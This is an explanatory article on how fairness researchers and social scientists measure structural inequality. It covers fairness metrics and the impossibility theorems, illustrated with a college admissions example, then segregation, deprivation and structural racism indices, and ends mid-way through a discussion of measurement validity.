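# Measuring structural inequality in algorithmic systems: joint work by fairness researchers and social scientists

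## What is structural inequality, and why can a fairness metric miss it?

Structural inequality means lasting differences in resources and opportunities that institutions, places and rules produce together, whether or not anyone intends them. A child in a poorly funded school district may reach adulthood with fewer qualifications than a child a few miles away, even though no teacher or official intended it. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied such patterns for decades. Computer scientists began studying them later, when hospitals, colleges, courts and employers started using programs that learn from past records to predict, for example, whether a student will drop out or a defendant will reoffend. Because the records come from unequal societies, the predictions can perpetuate that inequality.

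Research on algorithmic fairness relies mainly on fairness metrics, numbers that compare an algorithm's decisions or errors between groups. The groups usually follow a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as race or sex that law or custom protects from discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the literature to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants had been labeled "high risk" almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that "high risk" meant roughly the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct but used different fairness metrics, and neither metric measured why the two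 groups' reoffending rates differed.

### An injustice without a culprit

Work on algorithms and structure often starts from a story in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, by the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003). Sandy, a single mother of two, has to move because a developer is turning her building into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a place closer to work. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help, but the streets near the mall hold mostly single-family houses, the few apartments there cost too much, and most of the suburban ones she could afford are on the far side of the city. A housing subsidy would take about two years. After two months, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from her job, having put her savings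 into a down payment on a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which is the usual policy among landlords. She doesn't have the money and faces homelessness.

Young attributes Sandy's trouble to the normal activities of renters, buyers, lenders, brokers, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners. Sandy did nothing wrong, and her trouble was not unforeseeable bad luck, because anyone could have predicted a shortage of decent cheap housing in a city that leaves housing to the market.

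If a landlord turned Sandy away out of dislike for single mothers, that would be one person's biased decision. A court could hold the landlord liable, and with a fairer landlord in the same office Sandy would have the apartment. In Young's version, Sandy could not pay the deposit even if everyone involved were scrupulous. Under what Young calls the liability model, the way of thinking used in courtrooms, responsibility goes to the agent whose action caused the harm. The model fits the biased landlord well but is of little use in Sandy's case, since nobody can trace which condominium purchase led to which eviction.

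Young uses "structure" to mean the social positions people occupy, together with the rules, resources and physical surroundings that determine what a person in each position can do. People maintain structures by acting sensibly within them. For example, families move to the suburbs because they expect better schools and shops there. Their moves help bring those schools and shops, while the city neighborhoods they leave lose resources and become as undesirable as people thought they were. Highways and rail lines built under old planning decisions also limit where people like Sandy can live.

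Young uses the term "structural injustice", which adds a moral judgment to the description of the pattern. Young acknowledges that some people will deny that Sandy suffers an injustice, but assumes for the rest of the lecture that Sandy does. Researchers can measure structural inequality without deciding whether it is unjust, but anyone who wants to act on the measurement will have to address that question. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) applies the idea of structural injustice to automated decisions, where a chain of causes can produce an injustice even though nobody is to blame at any single step.

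### Three metrics and one college

Suppose a college uses a classifier, a program that sorts applicants into "accept" and "reject". P(X | Y) is the share of people in group Y for whom X is true. The three metrics below follow the definitions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), with college applicants in place of defendants.

- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the college accepts the same share of each group: P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B).
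- Equalized odds holds when qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, and unqualified applicants do too: P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B), and P(accepted | unqualified, A) = P(accepted | unqualified, B).
- Predictive parity holds when acceptance is equally good evidence of being qualified in both groups: P(qualified | accepted, A) = P(qualified | accepted, B). This share is the classifier's precision.

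ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was a failure of equalized odds. Northpointe's defense was predictive parity.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 500 count as qualified, but in B only 200 do, because B's schools were worse. The classifier accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of the rest in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
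| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Total accepted | 450 (45%) | 240 (24%) |
| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, so an auditor who checks only that metric will pass the system. But the system accepts 45% of applicants from A and 24% from B. Among accepted applicants, one in three from B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from A.

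All three metrics use only each person's group, whether they were qualified and whether they were accepted. None uses any information about the schools. If B's schools had been excellent, but the college had defined "qualified" by a course they happened not to teach, every number in the table could stay the same.

Demographic parity does detect a gap of 21 percentage points, but it cannot identify the cause. If B also had 500 qualified applicants and the classifier accepted only 40% of them, plus 8% of the rest, B would again end up with 240 places. In that case the software would be at fault, and the college could fix the problem by changing it. Worse schools need a different remedy, and the acceptance rates alone do not show which remedy applies.

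Metrics can also miss differences in the evidence behind a decision. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing algorithms that both distribute harm unevenly across groups. One recommends sending a patrol when a camera reports a crime in progress. The other forecasts crime from historical records. The paper finds the forecasting tool more troubling because its data have predictive value only in a world shaped by injustice.

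### Why the criteria conflict

No classifier that accepts anyone can meet all three criteria for these applicants, because the two groups have different base rates. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question, is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B.

Take demographic parity and equalized odds first. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times the acceptance rate for qualified people, plus the remaining share times the acceptance rate for unqualified people. If both groups face the same two acceptance rates, the gap between them is

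(0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21,

which is the 21 points in the table. The gap closes only when the base rates are equal, or when the classifier accepts unqualified people as readily as qualified ones and so is useless.

Chouldechova found the corresponding link between equalized odds and predictive parity. For any group with base rate p,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the classifier accepts. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom it rejects, and PPV is precision. For A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, and for B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8. Both come to 0.1, but only because the precisions differ. If the college wants B's precision to match A's 89% while still accepting 80% of B's qualified applicants, the false positive rate in B must fall to 2.5%. The classifier would then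 accept 20 of B's unqualified applicants instead of 80, so the group from the worse schools would lose 60 places and its overall acceptance rate would drop from 24% to 18%. Equalizing precision would also make the two groups' false positive rates unequal.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants scored by COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, the groups' error rates had to differ at any cut-off where COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

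Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about three conditions for algorithms that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration within groups means that in each group, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't have the outcome.

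A short calculation shows why these three conditions conflict. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not, with x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For A, where p = 0.5, this is x = 1 − y. For B, where p = 0.2, it is x = 0.25 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a risk score can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of those cases. The result also applies to scores given by people, such as a panel of admissions officers.

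It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers tolerated small disparities and found many models that were approximately fair on several conflicting metrics. In the college example, a much better classifier that accepts 95% of the qualified applicants and 1% of the rest would satisfy equalized odds, and its precision would be 99% in A and 96% in B, which most people would call close enough. Better prediction nearly removes the conflict between those two metrics, but it widens the gap in acceptance rates that the schools created, because the college would accept 48% of A and 20% of B.

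### Green's argument, and the reply

Ben Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the conflict between fairness definitions seems impossible to resolve only because researchers examine one decision in isolation. Green calls this usual method formal algorithmic fairness, after formal equality, the principle of treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, draws on legal and philosophical work on social hierarchy. Researchers using it first ask whether a disparity reflects a hierarchy between groups and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.

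A perfect predictor illustrates the difference. Green imagines a risk tool for pretrial detention that never errs. It would satisfy both metrics at issue in the COMPAS dispute but still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has put Black communities at higher risk of crime. Green objects that this would punish people for conditions that others imposed on them, while appearing fair. At the college, a perfect classifier would accept exactly 500 people from A and 200 from B. Equalized odds and predictive parity would both hold, but the acceptance gap would grow to 30 points.

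Green proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response reduces the disparity that feeds into the decision. If better schools raised B's qualified applicants from 200 to 500, the original classifier would accept 45% of each group with 89% precision, and all three metrics would hold without any change to the software. The structural response lowers the stakes for people who receive an unfavorable decision. For college admissions, that means more routes to a comfortable life without a degree. For pretrial detention, Green points to jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending. Green asks whether an algorithm could help with such reforms only after choosing them.

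The word "escaping" in Green's title is a slight overstatement. The impossibility theorems hold for as long as base rates differ, as Green accepts, and the college still has to admit students this year. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, shares Green's hope more cautiously, suggesting that people can make fairness possible over time by removing the inequalities that feed into local decisions. Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, reply that where equal base rates cannot be achieved, a predictive model may still be the most just option available, and that only case-by-case analysis can settle whether it is. Green makes a good argument about where to direct reform, but it gives an admissions office much less help in choosing between two imperfect classifiers in the meantime.

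Metrics on a single decision are hard to do without for that choice, because they detect real faults. Suppose the classifier accepted 80% of A's qualified applicants but only 60% of B's. Forty qualified people from B would lose places they would have received at A's acceptance rate. Better schools would not fix this gap, but equalized odds would detect it. Green also considers formal methods like this one appropriate where neither hierarchy nor harmful consequences are involved.

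In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied 168,550 student records from a Canadian college and an early warning system, software that scores students by their risk of not finishing their studies. They tested six ways of adjusting the scores without changing the underlying model, since colleges that buy a model from a vendor often cannot alter it. Fairness metrics converged while some groups' burden of errors persisted or grew. The researchers found this by separately counting struggling students who never appeared on an adviser's list and successful students who took up a scarce advising slot. Two of the six adjustments steered help toward groups that were already better off, because the code used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. The evidence comes from one college and simulated vendor restrictions, but it supports measuring these decisions, since a closer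 count of them exposed the failure.

A failed fairness metric still needs interpreting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but does not prove it, because the ratio changes with the base rate. In the college example, the classifier wrongly accepts 50 people and wrongly rejects 100 in group A, while in group B it wrongly accepts 80 and wrongly rejects 40. The ratio is four times as high in B, although the classifier has the same error rates for both groups.

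Fairness metrics are also less reliable for small groups. In a subgroup with only 20 qualified applicants, a classifier with a true acceptance rate of 80% could easily accept 13 or 19 of them by chance. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) therefore recommends that auditors run statistical tests that account for group size, instead of comparing one number with a fixed threshold.

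Group metrics may even help detect structural injustice. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats them as tests for its patterns, which are easier to find across a group than in any one person's case. The acceptance gap at the college is one of these patterns, but someone still has to examine the schools to explain it.

### Who does this work

Researchers who try to connect fairness metrics with structural inequality come from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and health research, and they often write together. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), a group that includes machine-learning researchers, philosophers and an author from a hospital system, argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that the field should measure social determinants, the conditions of places and institutions that shape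 everyone in them. Not all of these researchers agree that structural inequality should be quantified. Many of them meet at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization. Smaller workshops, such as one that the research institute Data & Society held online in March 2022, also include advocates.

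## How do social scientists measure structural inequality?

A college's acceptance rates can reveal a gap between two groups, but measuring the schools and neighborhoods behind that gap takes separate work. Social scientists have done this work for more than a century. In 1900 the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois sent 60 charts to an exhibit in Paris on the progress of African Americans since Emancipation. One plots the value of the town and city property that Black Georgians owned from 1870 to 1900, alongside the rise of the Ku Klux Klan and the lynchings, financial panic and disenfranchisement of the 1890s. The historian of science Evelynn Hammonds discussed the chart at a May 2022 workshop, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Structural Racism and Rigorous Models of Social Inequity* (2022).

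Du Bois's chart pairs a number with the events that changed it. Most measures used today give only a number for each place, which makes places easy to compare and lets an agency put the number straight into a payment formula. Critics object mainly to what the number leaves out.

### Segregation

The dissimilarity index is the standard measure of residential segregation. Its inputs are counts of two groups in each small area of a city, and its output is one number between 0 (both groups spread in the same way) and 1 (no area shared):

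D = ½ Σ |b_i/B − w_i/W|

Here b_i and w_i are the numbers of Black and white residents in area i, and B and W are the city's totals. The areas are usually census tracts, neighborhoods of about 1,200 to 8,000 people.

Suppose a town has two tracts. One has 800 white and 200 Black residents, and the other has 200 white and 800 Black residents. Each group numbers 1,000, so

D = ½ (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6.

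If the white residents stayed put, 600 of the 1,000 Black residents would have to change tracts before both tracts had the same mix.

D depends on where the boundaries are drawn, even if no one moves. If a researcher treats the whole town as one area, D is 0. If a finer map splits the mostly white tract into a part with 700 white residents and no Black residents and a part with 100 white and 200 Black residents, and splits the other tract the same way with the groups reversed, D over the four areas is ½ (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.8.

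D also ignores how large a group is. If the town had 20 and 80 Black residents instead of 200 and 800, D would still be 0.6. Sociologists therefore often add the isolation index, which is the share of residents in the average group member's tract who belong to the same group. For Black residents, it is 0.68 in the original town and 0.23 with the smaller Black population.

Both indices measure who lives in an area but not how those residents live together. The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva told the National Academies workshop that measured segregation has fallen since 1970 partly because of gentrification, which puts people in the same space while their lives there stay different. Bonilla-Silva gave Durham, North Carolina, as an example and advised researchers to measure contact between groups and to study life in a neighborhood before drawing conclusions from the mix of residents in census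 data.

The Index of Concentration at the Extremes brings in money. A researcher picks a privileged and a deprived group, often high-income white households and low-income Black households, and computes

ICE = (privileged − deprived) / total.

In a tract of 4,000 people with 600 in the privileged group and 1,400 in the deprived group, the Index of Concentration at the Extremes (ICE) is (600 − 1,400)/4,000 = −0.2. The scale runs from −1, where everyone is deprived, to 1, where everyone is privileged. A score of 0 is ambiguous, since a tract could have 1,000 people in each extreme group or nobody in either.

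### Deprivation indices

The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) measures the general economic condition of a neighborhood. Gopal Singh published it in 2003, using 17 items from the 1990 census, including poverty, unemployment, schooling, crowding, rent and home values. Singh used factor analysis, which finds items that rise and fall together across areas and weights each one by how closely it follows the common pattern. An area's score is the weighted sum of its 17 values.

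Most people who use the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) get it from the Neighborhood Atlas, a University of Wisconsin website that ranks census block groups (600 to 3,000 people) by national percentile. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, used these ranks in setting payments. Starting in 2023, groups of doctors and hospitals in one program could receive larger advance payments for patients who lived in areas at or above the 85th percentile.

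The Child Opportunity Index, which researchers at Brandeis University helped to launch in 2014, measures conditions that matter for children. It combines items such as test scores, preschool enrollment, air pollution and adult employment into three domains (education, health and environment, and social and economic conditions) and sorts tracts into five levels, from very low to very high opportunity. Its makers weight items partly by how well they predict later health and income. This is sensible for finding places where children do badly, but it means that the index predicts health and income partly because of how it was built.

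### Home values in the Area Deprivation Index

Weights from factor analysis apply to standardized values. For each item, the researcher subtracts the national average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts dollars and percentages on the same scale. Petterson (2023) rebuilt the index from census data in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* and showed that the Atlas team had instead multiplied Singh's weights by the raw values. The rebuilt ranks had a correlation above 0.9999 with the Atlas ranks.

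In a block group at the 85th percentile of each item, a poverty rate of 21% adds 0.21 × 0.0977, or about 0.02, to the score, while a median home value of $96,800 subtracts 96,800 × 0.0688, or about 6,660. Raising the poverty rate from 21% to 100% would change the score as much as lowering the median home value by $1.12. In Petterson's example, home value made up 64.1% of the score and income 34.7%, leaving 1.2% for the other 15 items.

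Houses in poor city neighborhoods can be expensive, so the error shifts money away from some of them. None of the 532 block groups in Washington, DC, reached the 85th percentile in the Atlas ranks, but 85 did once Petterson standardized the items. The share of block groups reaching that percentile rose from 1.5% to 16.0% in California and fell from 30% to 13.2% in Kansas, where houses are cheap. Across the country, only 54% of the block groups that qualified on the standardized index also qualified on the Atlas version.

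The Wisconsin researchers had already answered earlier critics in July 2023, in the Center for Health Disparities Research's *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* ("exposome" means all the environmental influences on a person's health). They argued that the critics had offered opinions without a well-validated alternative, and that nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles supported the index. In *About the Neighborhood Atlas and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*, the center still calls the ADI validated and now counts more than 2,500 papers. Petterson replies that almost any reasonable measure of poverty correlates with ill health, so such correlations cannot show that the ADI is built correctly.

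Later tests partly support the Wisconsin team. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, linked the health records of more than 2.8 million primary care patients to census surveys and death records. The Atlas ADI and a standardized ADI were the strongest area-based predictors of illness overall, so a neighborhood's home values and incomes are quite informative about its health. But in small towns and rural areas, the standardized version was the best of the area measures, while the Atlas version failed to predict even hypertension, which makes it a poor basis for a national payment formula.

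In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) built a replacement for the Atlas's Area Deprivation Index that uses standardized items, new weights and updated income and schooling thresholds. Its ranks differed from the Atlas ranks by 20 points or more in 26% of block groups. Where the ranks differed by less than 20 points, the two indices accounted for the variation in life expectancy about equally well. In the 3,332 tracts where they differed by at least 40 points, home to an estimated 13 million people, the new index accounted for 6.6 percentage points more of the variation.

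The three researchers were testing their own product, and all of them also worked on the study of 2.8 million patients. But a separate team's comparison of five indices supports the same conclusion. Two of that team's members report in the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas* that standardizing the ADI cut its disagreement with another common index, the Social Vulnerability Index, from 13.1% to 3.0%. They add that Medicare has since moved to a standardized alternative, while many local health departments and researchers still use the unstandardized ADI.

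### Structural racism as a score

Deprivation indices don't include race. Structural racism is harder to measure because, as Adams, Musci and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multidimensional Approach to Measure Structural Racism*, the term has no standard definition. Many scholars accept one Zinzi Bailey and colleagues proposed in 2017: all the ways in which a society fosters racial discrimination through systems that reinforce one another, such as housing, schooling, employment, credit and courts. If the systems reinforce one another, a measure of only one is incomplete, so researchers have moved from single indicators, such as incarceration rates, to indices that cover several domains. Amissah, Crump and colleagues (2026) describe several of these indices in *Developing an Index to Measure Structural Racism*.

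The simplest indexes add up many variables. For the Structural Racism Effect Index, Zachary Dyer and colleagues collected 42 variables for each census tract, grouped into nine domains: schooling, jobs, income, wealth, housing, transport, criminal justice, physical surroundings and social ties. They standardized each variable, summed the variables within each domain, standardized those sums and added them together. The index has an average of 0, and a higher score means greater disadvantage. Every domain counts equally, which is easy to explain, but no particular evidence supports it.

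The County Structural Racism index, by Geoff Dougherty and colleagues, measures gaps between Black and white residents of the same county in five domains (housing, education, employment, health care and criminal justice), using dissimilarity indices or ratios of rates. A county where everyone is poor can score low on this index and high on Dyer's.

Another approach treats structural racism as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that shows itself in several things people can count. For each indicator j in place i, the researcher assumes

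x_ij = λ_j × η_i + e_ij,

where η_i is the hidden level of structural racism in the place, λ_j is how strongly the indicator reflects it, and e_ij is whatever else affects that indicator. Software then finds the values of λ that best reproduce the correlations among the indicators, and each place receives an estimate of η. *A State-Level Examination into Structural Racism and Racialized Disparities* uses a model of this kind for US states, which Tyson Brown and colleagues developed. Its indicators include the Black-to-white ratios of arrest, unemployment and poverty rates and the white-to-Black ratios of college completion, homeownership and voting. Ratios lose the level: a state with poverty rates of 10% and 5% looks the same as one with 40% and 20%.

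The latent approach also assumes that the indicators vary together because they share one underlying cause. *Developing an Intergenerational Model of Structural Racism Exposure among Women* shows how this assumption can fail. It linked South Carolina birth certificates from 1989 to 2020 into 37,544 family trees of Black mothers and fitted a model with 22 county indicators. The final model excludes political participation because that domain fitted so badly, and the economic indicators were significant for the mothers but not for the grandmothers. The poor fit means that voting did not vary across counties in step with the other domains. Exclusion from politics may still have been important, but a reader who sees only the final score can't tell that it is missing.

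### What the scores predict about health

Lawrence, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Manifestations of Structural Racism and Inequities in Cardiovascular Health Across US Neighborhoods*, sorted 71,915 census tracts, 97% of the US total, into fifths by Dyer's index and compared their disease rates. They adjusted for age, sex, region, racial mix, insurance and access to doctors. Stroke was 1.99 times as common in the highest fifth as in the lowest, coronary heart disease and diabetes 1.80 times, and obesity 1.40 times. They also matched 6,474 pairs of tracts within 50 miles of each other, one in the highest fifth and one in the lowest, with residents of similar ages and similar medical care. On average, 4.8% of adults in the disadvantaged tracts had had a stroke, compared with 2.2% in the matched tracts.

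The federal health agency that publishes these disease rates estimates them by surveying a sample of adults and using a statistical model to predict the rate in each tract from the make-up of its population. Validation studies found the estimates close to direct survey results. But if the model uses traits such as education to predict illness, and the index also includes education, then some of the association comes from the method. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, since so many other studies have found the same direction, but the exact ratios are less certain than their very narrow margins of error suggest.

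Gaddy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *County-Level Structural Racism Indices and Racial Disparities in Lung Cancer Care*, studied the records of 54,344 Medicare beneficiaries, 10.3% of them Black, who were diagnosed with non-small cell lung cancer between 2013 and 2019. They scored each patient's county on both Dyer's index and Dougherty's. Patients in the most disadvantaged fifth of counties on Dyer's index had 0.66 times the odds of surviving two years, compared with patients in the least disadvantaged fifth. Since 40.5% of patients in the least disadvantaged counties survived two years, this implies a survival rate of about 31% in the most disadvantaged.

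Dougherty's index gave a different picture.

| County index | Neighborhood income, lowest fifth | Neighborhood income, highest fifth | Two-year survival, lowest fifth | Two-year survival, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer's (disadvantage) | $86,100 | $44,600 | 40.5% | 30.1% |
| Dougherty's (Black-white gaps) | $52,200 | $71,300 | 32.6% | 36.1% |

Counties with wide gaps between Black and white residents tend to be richer, and their patients as a whole lived slightly longer, but only white patients benefited. White patients' estimated survival rose from 30.4% in the most equal fifth of counties to 36.8% in the least equal, while Black patients' survival stayed at about 27% to 28%. The survival gap between the groups was 2.6 points in the most equal counties, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and 10 points in the least equal.

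Gaddy and colleagues conclude that greater structural racism is associated with poorer care for Black patients but not for white patients. Their survival figures support a narrower claim, that Black patients did about equally badly everywhere and did not share the advantage white patients had in unequal counties. That would still be a striking finding, and Dyer's index alone would not have revealed it, because the gap between Black and white patients was about the same at every level of disadvantage.

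The names of the indices can mislead. Lawrence and colleagues call Dyer's index a measure of structural racism, while Gaddy and colleagues use the same index to measure deprivation. Even in the tracts with the largest share of white residents, Lawrence and colleagues found coronary heart disease 1.71 times as common in the highest fifth of index scores as in the lowest. They read this as evidence that structural racism harms everyone who lives where its effects are strong, and they mention Appalachia. A skeptic could equally say that the index detects poverty, whatever caused it. We can't tell from the correlation with disease which reading is right.

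### Areas and the people in them

An area score is an average, and treating it as true of each resident is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. If two tracts have 1,000 people each, and 30% are poor in the first and 10% in the second, a program that helps everyone in the first tract and no one in the second reaches 700 people who aren't poor and misses 100 who are.

Limburg and colleagues found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.33 between area measures and individuals' own education, poverty and occupation. Squaring these correlations shows that area measures account for 1% to 11% of the variation in residents' own circumstances, so a hospital that fills in a patient's missing income from a zip code is mostly guessing.

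Defenders of area measures reply that the scores are meant to describe surroundings, such as housing quality and the local job market, not a person's income. In Limburg and colleagues' data, area measures generally predicted hypertension, diabetes and chronic kidney disease better than individual measures did, but a person's own education and household poverty best predicted death. The Census Bureau (2026) therefore suggests using area measures to find communities at risk of chronic disease and individual data to study differences in mortality. Area measures are also cheaper to collect and harder to falsify, and Britain and New Zealand have long used them to distribute health funding.

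The comparison put the individual measures at a slight disadvantage, however, because they came from a survey that patients might have answered at any time from 2005 to 2022, while the diagnoses dated from 2019 to 2021. Someone who was poor when surveyed may not have been poor when diagnosed, and such errors weaken an individual measure. The researchers also tested each measure in a separate model, so their results don't show how much an area's score adds once a person's income is known.

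How much area size matters depends on the measure and the range of sizes compared. Limburg and colleagues found that block groups and tracts predicted health about equally well. The Wisconsin center recommends using the ADI only for block groups and warns that linking it to larger areas introduces error. This is a fair objection to Gladish and colleagues' tract and county comparisons, which required averaging the Atlas scores, but not to their block-group results.

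Surveys reach few people in each small area, so estimates for these areas can be imprecise. In the 10% of block groups with the fewest homeowners, Petterson found an average margin of error of $105,418 on the median home value, the item that dominates the Atlas score. Estimates for larger areas are more precise but hide differences within those areas. Amissah and colleagues wanted data by zip code or county but could get some of it, including federal crime and child welfare data, only by state.

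### From association to cause

The heart disease and lung cancer studies both compare places at one point in time, so neither shows that a high score makes people ill. Illness can push people into cheaper neighborhoods, and residents of one area may share habits or jobs that affect their health. Gaddy and colleagues had no data on smoking, a serious gap in a study of lung cancer.

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. If discrimination leaves a neighborhood with fewer insured people and fewer doctors, adjusting for insurance and doctors removes part of the harm the model is supposed to measure. Lawrence and colleagues adjusted for both, so their ratios may be too low. They ran the analysis with and without smoking, because smoking might be a separate cause of heart disease or a result of living in a disadvantaged area, and the associations held either way. Gaddy and colleagues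 left cancer stage out of their survival model for a similar reason, because late diagnosis may be one way inequality leads to death.

Experiments can give stronger evidence about causes, but they are rare. In the 1990s the US government held a lottery among families in public housing and offered some of them vouchers that they could use only in low-poverty neighborhoods. Jens Ludwig and colleagues reported in 2011 that women in those families later had lower rates of extreme obesity and diabetes than women who received no voucher. Because the vouchers were assigned by lottery, it is unlikely that the difference arose from healthier women choosing better areas. However, the experiment tested a move from a poorer to a less poor neighborhood, and researchers cannot randomly assign histories of segregation to counties.

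For some purposes the cause doesn't matter. A health department that wants to send mobile clinics to the places with the most untreated diabetes needs an index that predicts diabetes, but if it wants to reduce diabetes by changing housing policy, it needs to know whether housing is a cause.

### The case against a single index

Margaret Hicken, a population health researcher at the University of Michigan, made the broadest objection at the National Academies workshop, arguing that a universal index loses most of the information about racism. Hicken said the makers of an index can include only institutions that have administrative data at the chosen level, and must assume, usually without evidence, that the parts combine in the same way in every place and period. Hicken accepted that an index may help with particular questions but denied that indices are indicators of structural racism. Hicken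 favored measuring specific local features, such as historical redlining (the marking of Black neighborhoods as bad risks for mortgages), police killings, court fines and fees, or past lynchings, and matching each to a theory of how it affects health.

The South Carolina study supports Hicken's point about time, since the same economic indicators did not work for two generations in one state. But a list of separate features has weaknesses too. If courts, schools and employers reinforce one another, a study of redlining alone will either attribute the combined effects of the whole system to redlining or miss them. An agency also can't rank 200,000 block groups for funding from such a list.

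As a compromise, Amissah and colleagues plan to use their index only to describe context, in models that also include each person's own circumstances. An expert panel that included community leaders helped them choose its 144 indicators. They are still working on the index, partly because many datasets lack the figures they need, especially for Hispanic communities. All such indices depend on public surveys that a government can cut back or withdraw.

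The right measure depends on its purpose. A standardized deprivation index is good enough now for distributing money, provided someone checks that it works in rural areas as well as in cities. To explain why Black patients gain nothing from living in a rich but unequal county, researchers need to examine that county's hospitals, housing and courts separately. Anyone who uses these indices to audit an algorithm faces the same choice.

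## Does the recorded outcome mean what the system takes it to mean?

The fairness metrics in the college example all relied on a column that marked each applicant as qualified or not. Somebody had to choose what counted as qualified, perhaps a course, a test score or a grade average, and none of the metrics can show whether that choice was good. Most systems that score people have a similar column. For example, a hospital that wants to know who needs care has records of what each patient's care cost, and a court that wants to know who will commit another crime has records only of whom the police arrested.

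Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from mismatches between what a system records and what it takes the record to mean, and that social scientists already have tools for finding them. Their approach, measurement modeling, starts from a construct, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or socioeconomic status. An operationalization is the set of assumptions and procedures that turns the construct into something people can record, and a measurement is the resulting number.

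The simplest operationalization is a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. Jacobs (2021) writes in *Measurement as governance*, "All proxies are measurement models." For example, using income for socioeconomic status assumes that the two are the same thing and that the income records contain no errors, even though it seems to involve no model.

Errors matter most when they differ between groups. Suppose someone measures a person's height, h, several times with a ruler. Each reading is

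reading = h + e,

where e is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the average of many readings comes close to h. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Both men and women overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by more. However many profiles a researcher averages, the estimated gap between men and women will be too large.

### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

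A reliable measurement stays the same when what it measures has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's pay over a one-month period that began with the claim, so someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Running the same claimant's pay through the system with different start dates would have exposed the problem.

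Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds:

- Face validity means that the results look plausible. Income ranks a chief executive above a barista in socioeconomic status, as most people would expect.
- Content validity means that the operationalization covers the whole construct and nothing else. Income misses the status of an artist who earns little but owns a lot.
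- Convergent validity means that the results agree with other sound measures of the same construct. A model gave the fifth-grade teacher Sarah Wysocki a low score, although the principal, colleagues and parents all gave excellent reviews.
- Discriminant validity means that the results do not track some other construct. A measure of socioeconomic status that correlated perfectly with gender would fail.
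- Predictive validity means that the results predict related facts the measure does not use. Taller people generally weigh more, so height readings should help to predict weight.
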